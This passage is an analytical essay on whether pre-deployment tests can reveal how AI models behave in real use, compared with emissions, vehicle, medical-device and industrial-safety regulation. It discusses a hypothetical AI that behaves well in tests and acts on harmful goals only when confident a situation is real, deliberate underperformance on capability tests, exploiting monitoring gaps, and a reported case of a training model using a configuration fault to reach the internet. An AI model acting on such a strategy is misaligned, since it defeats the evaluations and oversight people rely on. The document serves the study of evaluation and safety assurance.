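Developers can remove many signs of a test by using real tasks and better imitations of tools. Replayed conversations are an example. Williams and colleagues found that models reasoned about grading at a similar rate in replays and in real use. But some researchers argue that one difference will always remain, and call it the safe-to-dangerous shift. Their argument runs as follows:

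1. Before developers trust a system, they have to test it where it can't do serious harm.
2. A useful deployment gives the system some power to affect the world, and with it some power to do harm.
3. So the test withholds a power that deployment grants, however realistic everything else is.
4. If the system can perceive this difference and acts on it, good behaviour in the test doesn't show how it will behave with the power.

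The first premise describes what testers intend but don't always achieve, as with the Anthropic evaluations that reached real organisations. A model that mistakes a real system for part of a test may do harm it would otherwise have avoided.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. In a test of a single decision, testers can prevent harm without revealing the difference from deployment. They can let the agent choose a harmful action, then block the action before it takes effect. Up to the moment it chooses, the agent may have seen exactly what it would have seen in deployment.

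After blocking an action, testers have to end the test or invent what happens next. A deployed agent might work for days and see the consequences of thousands of actions, and each consequence the testers invent has to be consistent with the earlier ones. Fooling the system most of the time is also not enough, because a system that waits for a good opportunity to do harm needs to recognise only a few real ones.

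The same difficulty affects attempts to measure, before release, whether a model recognises tests. If developers build a mock test and a mock deployment, and a new model behaves the same in both, there are two possible explanations. The model may be unable to tell tests from deployment, or it may have recognised both settings as tests, since both are safe and neither is a real deployment. To conclude that the model can't tell the difference, the developers would have to show that real deployment is at least as hard to distinguish from a test as their two mock settings are from each other. For that, they would need to know how deployment will look to the model before they deploy it.

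Records of earlier models can help because those models have been in real use. But OpenAI warns that the next generation of models may easily identify an environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation. An earlier model's failure to tell a test from deployment is therefore only modest evidence that its successor will also fail.

### The cost of staging a test

The essay *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* makes a general argument from the difficulty of imitating deployment. It is about whether tests before deployment would catch an AI that is capable, has harmful goals, plans strategically and knows roughly how its developers test it. The essay doesn't claim that such a system is likely.

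This AI would behave well by default and act on its own goals only if it had strong evidence that an opportunity was real. It might never find direct proof, but it could estimate how much time and money it would take to fake its situation, and conclude that the situation is probably real if the amount is implausibly large. A tester can invent a question in a minute, but imitating a large company's work, with years of consistent records, might take more time and money than any tester would spend.

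Important work tends to need a lot of real information, which is hard to imitate, so testers often can't feasibly stage the situations where failure would be most serious. The AI could foresee this and wait for one of those situations before misbehaving. The essay calls this a conjecture, because a formal proof would need a measure of how the resources required for a test grow with the complexity of the task, and nobody has one.

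If the argument is right, passing tests should not change anyone's estimate of the chance that the AI has harmful goals. Suppose the developers put that chance at 1% beforehand. A harmless system would pass every test, and so would a strategic system with harmful goals, so their estimate should still be 1% after 3,000 passes.

The conclusion depends on the AI never making a mistake. Suppose it misbehaves by accident in 1 test in 1,000, and these slips are independent. It would then have a 95% chance of slipping at least once in 3,000 tests, so 3,000 clean passes would reduce the 1% to about 0.05%. Real models do make mistakes, so tests are more informative about them than about the AI in the argument. But the slips may not be independent, and a system that handles one test correctly will probably handle a hundred similar ones.

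The effort needed to stage a test also varies. A developer can reuse its own records, code and past conversations, as OpenAI did with its employees' coding tasks. According to the essay, imitating a company's internal work is much harder for outsiders. Developers can also test more kinds of situation by having other AI systems write some of the supporting material, although a more capable model may also be better at finding flaws in the test.

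The essay considers giving the AI less information. Doing this only in tests would fail, because the AI could then recognize deployment by the extra information. Developers would have to limit the information in deployment too, for example by giving the deployed AI images no sharper than the ones they can fake. This makes the test more informative but the system less useful, since an AI can't prepare a company's tax return, for instance, without seeing the accounts.

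Developers could also add flaws to deployment so that flaws no longer indicate a test. The essay rejects this because developers can copy only the flaws they know about and can't safely corrupt information that the task depends on. It recommends having people try to tell the actual test and deployment apart.

### Limits on what a system can recognise

Developers can put an upper limit on evaluation awareness by giving skilled reviewers everything the model would see and asking them to pick out the real deployments. If the reviewers can't do it, a model with no more than human ability probably can't either.

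Suppose reviewers study 300 real cases mixed with tests and never confidently identify a real case as real. By the 3/n rule, similar reviewers would do so in at most about 1% of such cases. This limit is more relevant than their average accuracy because the system in the cost argument acts only when it is confident. But at a million cases a day, 1% is still 10,000. The limit also applies only to cases like the 300, which may include few high-stakes ones.

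Human reviewers recognized almost all of the agent tests in Needham and colleagues' collection as tests, so those tests would have failed this check. Newer tests may pass, but a pass stops being good evidence as models improve, and a model may notice patterns across thousands of pages that no reviewer has time to read.

### Evidence that does not rest on behaviour

Internal readouts could show whether a model recognised a test even when it didn't mention this or act differently. Developers could then give more weight to tests it didn't recognise. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 57% of transcripts scored below 6, meaning that in those transcripts the readouts did not connect awareness of the test to any choice the model made. But these may be easier cases, where the model had little reason to misbehave.

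To validate the readout, researchers also need examples where they know whether the model believed it was being tested. They can get these from deployment for older models, but not for one awaiting release. Suppressing the features that represent being tested gives better evidence of how they affect behaviour, but a model with no representation of a test doesn't necessarily behave like one that believes it is in deployment.

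Business Standard reports that Anthropic is making its evaluations more realistic, partly by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts, but also plans to keep using other arguments alongside them. One such argument is that the system couldn't do serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks the ability or the permissions. Evidence about permissions doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test. For example, an engineer can check that an agent has no password for a database without testing how the agent would use one.

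Arguments that a model lacks an ability are less independent of testing, because developers usually measure ability with tests, and a model can deliberately underperform on them. Monitoring the system during deployment avoids the need to imitate real use, but Anthropic warns that models may also understand their monitoring better than researchers believe. They could then exploit gaps in it.

The portable instruments that exposed Volkswagen monitored its cars in a way the software had not been designed to recognise, and they came about five years after the first of those cars went on sale. Pollution built up in the meantime, but regulators could still order repairs. If an AI system could do irreversible harm with a single action, its developers would have to limit its permissions before deployment, because detecting the problem afterwards would be too late.

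## What standards and regulators accept as close enough

Europe's approval test for new cars now includes portable instruments like the ones researchers used to expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Anyone who writes such a test has to decide in advance which differences from real use to tolerate, who must show that a system stays within those limits, and what happens when conditions change.

### On-road emissions tests

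European regulators were already preparing an on-road test when the Volkswagen case became public, and new types of car have had to pass one since September 2017. Temperature and speed vary on a road, so the rules set ranges. Under the Euro 6 standard, normal conditions are 0 to 30°C and up to 700 metres above sea level, and extended conditions are −7 to 35°C and up to 1,300 metres. A test trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes, with the distance split roughly equally between town, country roads and motorways. The rules also limit how harshly or gently the driver may drive.

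Any trip within these ranges can serve as a test, so software can't detect the test from a fixed pattern of speeds. This also makes the measurement less precise, so the rules multiply the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor". The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides from a diesel car is 80 milligrams per kilometre. The first factor was 2.1, which allowed 168 milligrams on the road and gave manufacturers time to improve their cars. For car types approved since September 2023, the factor is 1.1, which allows 88 milligrams and is meant to cover only the error of the portable instruments.

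In extended conditions, testers divide the measured emissions by 1.6 before comparing them with the limit. A car that emits 140 milligrams per kilometre throughout a trip at −5°C therefore counts as emitting 87.5 and passes, although its actual emissions are 75% above the laboratory limit.

The test does not cover a trip at −10°C. For such trips, regulators rely on a separate ban on "defeat devices", which weaken the emissions controls in normal use. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against software that kept the controls fully effective only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres, because colder weather is normal in much of Europe.

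The ranges also don't form an operational profile. Someone who only drives 3 kilometres to work and back with a cold engine never makes a trip like the test, so a pass doesn't give a good estimate of that car's average emissions. But authorities and independent laboratories can repeat the test on cars already in use, so the evidence doesn't depend on the manufacturer alone.

### Driverless vehicles and the conditions they are built for

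The manufacturer of a driverless vehicle chooses and declares its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. Lin and colleagues regard this domain as part of the safety claim, so extending the claim beyond it takes further evidence. If the delivery robot's makers excluded snow from its domain, they would no longer need test trips in snow, but they would need a reason to believe that the robot stays indoors when it snows.

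EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, explicitly requires the vehicle to detect when it is about to leave its domain and to bring itself to a safe state. This works for conditions the vehicle can sense, such as darkness, but is less help with a film of water that its sensors don't register.

The manufacturer has to demonstrate safety across the domain. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's documents and has the vehicle tested on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer may use simulation for some of the evidence, but must show that the simulator is accurate enough for that purpose, partly by comparing it with physical tests. United Nations guidelines combine the same methods and add monitoring of vehicles in service. A UN working party approved a draft global regulation along these lines in January 2026.

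No single method could show that a vehicle is safe enough. The EU regulation mentions an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this by driving would take 30 million hours without a death. Approval tests on a track and on the road last a tiny fraction of that, so they can catch serious faults in the scenarios the authority picks but can't confirm that the vehicle meets the target. The case that it does rests on simulation and on arguments about the design.

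Data from deployment can then test the claim. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Kusano and colleagues that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with benchmarks for human drivers. That is only about a fortieth of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to test a claim about deaths. The comparison also depends on matching the human benchmark to the places and conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo had the mileage records that made the study possible but also an interest in the result, so Lin and colleagues want independent teams to repeat such work where they can.

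### Simulations of medical devices

In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a framework in which the evidence a simulation needs depends on what is at stake. The framework draws on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The FDA sets no range of conditions for simulations of medical devices.

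The manufacturer first states the question it wants to answer. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024), an FDA scientist's presentation of the guidance, adds that this question should be about the real world. The manufacturer then describes the model's context of use, meaning the model's role in answering the question, and grades the risk of relying on the model. This risk combines model influence, which is the weight given to the simulation relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the harm a wrong decision could do.

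Suppose a company makes a stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open, in 40 sizes. The stent has to survive ten years of heartbeats, or nearly 400 million cycles of bending and stretching. The company could use a simulation to find the size under the most strain, then flex real stents of that size in a machine for 400 million cycles. Or it could submit the simulation alone. The decision consequence is the same in both plans, because a broken stent would do a patient the same harm. But the simulation has far more influence in the second plan, so the company would need much better evidence that the simulation is right.

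The smaller the margin between the calculated strain and the metal's limit, the more accurate the simulation has to be. If the simulation calculates a peak strain of 0.3% and the metal can withstand 0.4%, the true strain could be a third higher than calculated before the stent was at risk of failing. A simulation that is usually within 5% of measured strains would then be accurate enough, but one that is sometimes 40% too low would not.

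The company also has to show that those measurements are relevant. If it measured strain in stents inside a straight tube, but surgeons will put them in an artery that bends with the patient's knee, a simulation's agreement with the tube measurements is weak evidence that it can predict strain in the artery. V&V 40 requires the company to judge relevance separately from how well the simulation matches the measurements, so it can't make up for irrelevant measurements by taking more of them. If it later wants to sell the stent for a different artery, the context of use has changed and it has to assess the simulation again.

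The framework, which Pathmanathan describes as "not prescriptive", doesn't convert a grade of risk into a maximum error or a required number of samples. The manufacturer proposes what is enough, and the FDA reviews the proposal. This flexibility suits a field with devices as different as knee implants and heart valves, but two reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

The FDA's device guidance also leaves out learned models used on their own, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* points out, and applies only to models built on physics or known mechanisms. The FDA has since proposed a similar grading for some of the models it left out. Its draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about drugs places each model on a grid of influence and consequence, according to the law firm Faegre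 Drinker (2025).

### Earlier use as evidence

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows a company to rely on an existing component's record when putting it into a new safety system. The standard calls this "proven in use". It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions in continuous use, level 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each higher level allows a tenth as many as the level below.

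The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements for a proven-in-use claim "very demanding". The user needs recorded hours of operation, a system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, a history of software revisions, and evidence that the new application is "clearly comparable". A supplier may do the assessment, but the end user keeps overall responsibility. Omron, a maker of industrial controls, notes that even with this record, the designer must still calculate how often the hardware will fail at random and decide how the system reacts when it detects a fault.

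The hours follow from the 3/n rule. Level 1 requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for 95% confidence, and 460,000 for 99%. Level 2 requires ten times as many. The standard includes a table of these figures, while ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, gives little justification for its own figures, according to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*.

What counts as the same use is harder to define. Omron explains that if the earlier conditions differ "in any way", the user needs analysis and testing as well as the record of earlier use. But Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, objects that the software part of the 2010 edition requires only "sufficiently similar" use, and he uses an invented case to show how that can go wrong.

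A company's temperature sensors have run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure, enough for level 1. They normally work in air at about 100°C. Occasionally a fault raises the air to 500°C and the plant shuts down, which also restarts the sensor's software. A new customer's plant reaches 500°C for a few hours every day and keeps running. The sensor's specification covers both plants, so an assessor accepts them as similar. The company has also had to replace some of the sensor's chips, and the new ones send more error signals in the heat. When four signals arrive at once, the software runs out of space to log them, and the third time this happens, the software stops. In the new plant, the sensor fails about every two weeks, some 300 times as often as level 1 allows.

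The old record was accurate but did not cover the new conditions, as with Ariane 5's reused software. Restarts had protected the software in every earlier plant, and nobody had listed them as a condition because they had always happened.

Ladkin would require the same distribution of inputs in the old use and the new one, together with perfect detection of failures. Almost no record would qualify if this were taken literally, since no two plants are identical. A less strict approach is to use the density ratio to discount the record according to how much the inputs differ. If extreme heat were ten times as common in the new plant and nothing else had changed, half a million hours of the old record would support the same claim as 50,000 hours with the new plant's mix of inputs, far short of the 300,000 that level 1 requires. An assessor who made this calculation would have rejected the sensor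 even without knowing about the restarts.

But stricter rules on records can put a company that keeps good records at a disadvantage. Later in Ladkin's story, the company repairs the software, checks it thoroughly and collects another half a million clean hours in hot plants. A customer then asks for level 2. The company is 2.5 million hours short, so it tells the customer to come back in two or three years. A competitor with poorer records followed the standard's development procedures, so its sensor is accepted for level 2 at once. Ladkin also sketches a way to get more evidence from the same hours, by using them to estimate how the program moves between internal states, but he leaves open whether that would justify the higher level.

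Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls reviewing such a claim for the US nuclear regulator. A company wanted to use its software in new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. One copy running for 50 years accumulates 438,000 hours, which is enough for level 1 and about a seventh of what level 2 needs. Many copies would provide more usable hours if their conditions matched the new reactor's and someone had tracked their failures.

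### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea of comparable conditions to data. Under Article 10, the training and test data for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess borrowers, must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the intended use, as far as the system's purpose requires. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to show this. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data that reflect its setting is presumed to meet this requirement.

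The Act sets no numerical threshold for how closely the data must match deployment. A hiring tool tested on French applications would probably need more evidence before a provider offered it to Polish employers, but Article 10 doesn't specify how much. Even test applications from the right country won't show whether recruiters will read past the first five names the tool lists. A provider that substantially modifies the system has to assess it again, and a customer who uses a system for a new high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties.

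Article 60 lets providers test such systems in real conditions before they go on sale. The national authority must approve the test plan, but in many cases the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. A test can last six months and be extended once for another six. Participants must generally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

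These protections are sensible, but they make the test less like deployment. Applicants who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and a recruiter who knows that every decision can be reversed may check the tool's work more or less carefully than usual. A six-month test can also miss the season when most graduates apply.

Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, Article 10 and the other duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 60 is in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers can therefore already use its procedure for real-world tests, though Article 10's data requirement doesn't bind them yet.

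### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few users first and widens access if nothing goes badly wrong, so each stage serves as a test for the next. OpenAI (2024) describes doing this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company released a family of models gradually and looked for misuse after each step. When it saw no significant misuse, it released the full model for anyone to download.

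The earlier releases were weak evidence about the full model, because they involved smaller and less capable models. Releasing the full model was also irreversible, since nobody can recall a file that people have already copied. OpenAI offered the next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers, where it could still change or withdraw access.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages for its current models. In the research stage, a model works in a closed environment without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, it becomes available to other people and organisations. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

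During research, OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet rely on the model to behave well. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's good behaviour and on controls built into the product. A research stage without harmful incidents is therefore evidence about the model and its isolation together. If the isolation blocked every harmful action, the lack of incidents shows little about what the model would do without it, unless OpenAI also counts the attempts.

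It does look for attempts, and some have succeeded. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a configuration fault to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November account. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

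The reviews can also end in a refusal. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope, its head of safety systems said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at persisting when a task became difficult, and she described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within scope. So the stages are more than a formality, but one refusal doesn't show how well the models that pass will behave.

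### Whether early stages are large and risky enough

One objection to staged release is that early stages are smaller than later ones. Suppose 1,000 employees each give a model 20 tasks a day for 30 days, and none of the 600,000 tasks ends in a serious failure. If those tasks are typical of later use, the rate of serious failures could still be as high as 1 in 200,000. At 10 million tasks a day after release, that would be 50 serious failures a day.

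The same arithmetic shows how fast a developer can safely expand. If n uses pass without a failure and the next stage has k times as many, the developer should be prepared for up to

(3/n) × kn = 3k

failures in it. Expanding tenfold means being ready for 30. That may be acceptable if each failure is a lost parcel and the developer can pull back after the first few. If a single failure would be a disaster, even a next stage of the same size is too large to justify by counting, because the ceiling still allows three.

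Early users also differ from later ones. OpenAI's employees have little reason to use a model for fraud, so a month of their work contains almost no attempts at it, and the overlap condition fails for misuse. The sizes of the stages don't fix this. To observe misuse, a developer would have to recruit people to attack the model, which is a stress test rather than ordinary use.

For some risks, the stakes don't rise from one stage to the next. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's employees can connect models to the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure. A member of the public who asks for a recipe gives the model much less power. Internal deployment may be the most dangerous stage for a failure such as leaking the company's secrets, and the stage before it is a closed environment with little to leak.

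### Who checks, and whether the rules work

OpenAI largely decides for itself whether a model may proceed, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that such decisions should ideally rest on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable. The paper treats this as an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

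In November 2026 OpenAI also announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as embedded assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The limits matter because employees often know of differences between a test and real use that nobody has written down.

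Governments have not yet set a standard for how closely a test must match deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) finds that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. The institute wants to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements.

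There seems to be no published study of whether systems accepted as proven in use, or on the strength of a simulation graded by risk, do better in service than systems the rules would have rejected. Such a study would be hard because rejected systems rarely go into service. Ladkin's sensor is an invented case, so it shows that the software rule can fail but not how often it does. A regulator could get some evidence by comparing the failure rate each applicant claims at approval with the rate in use, as OpenAI did with its forecasts for GPT-5.4. It would be easiest to start with emissions, because anyone with the right instruments can measure a car on the road years after its approval.
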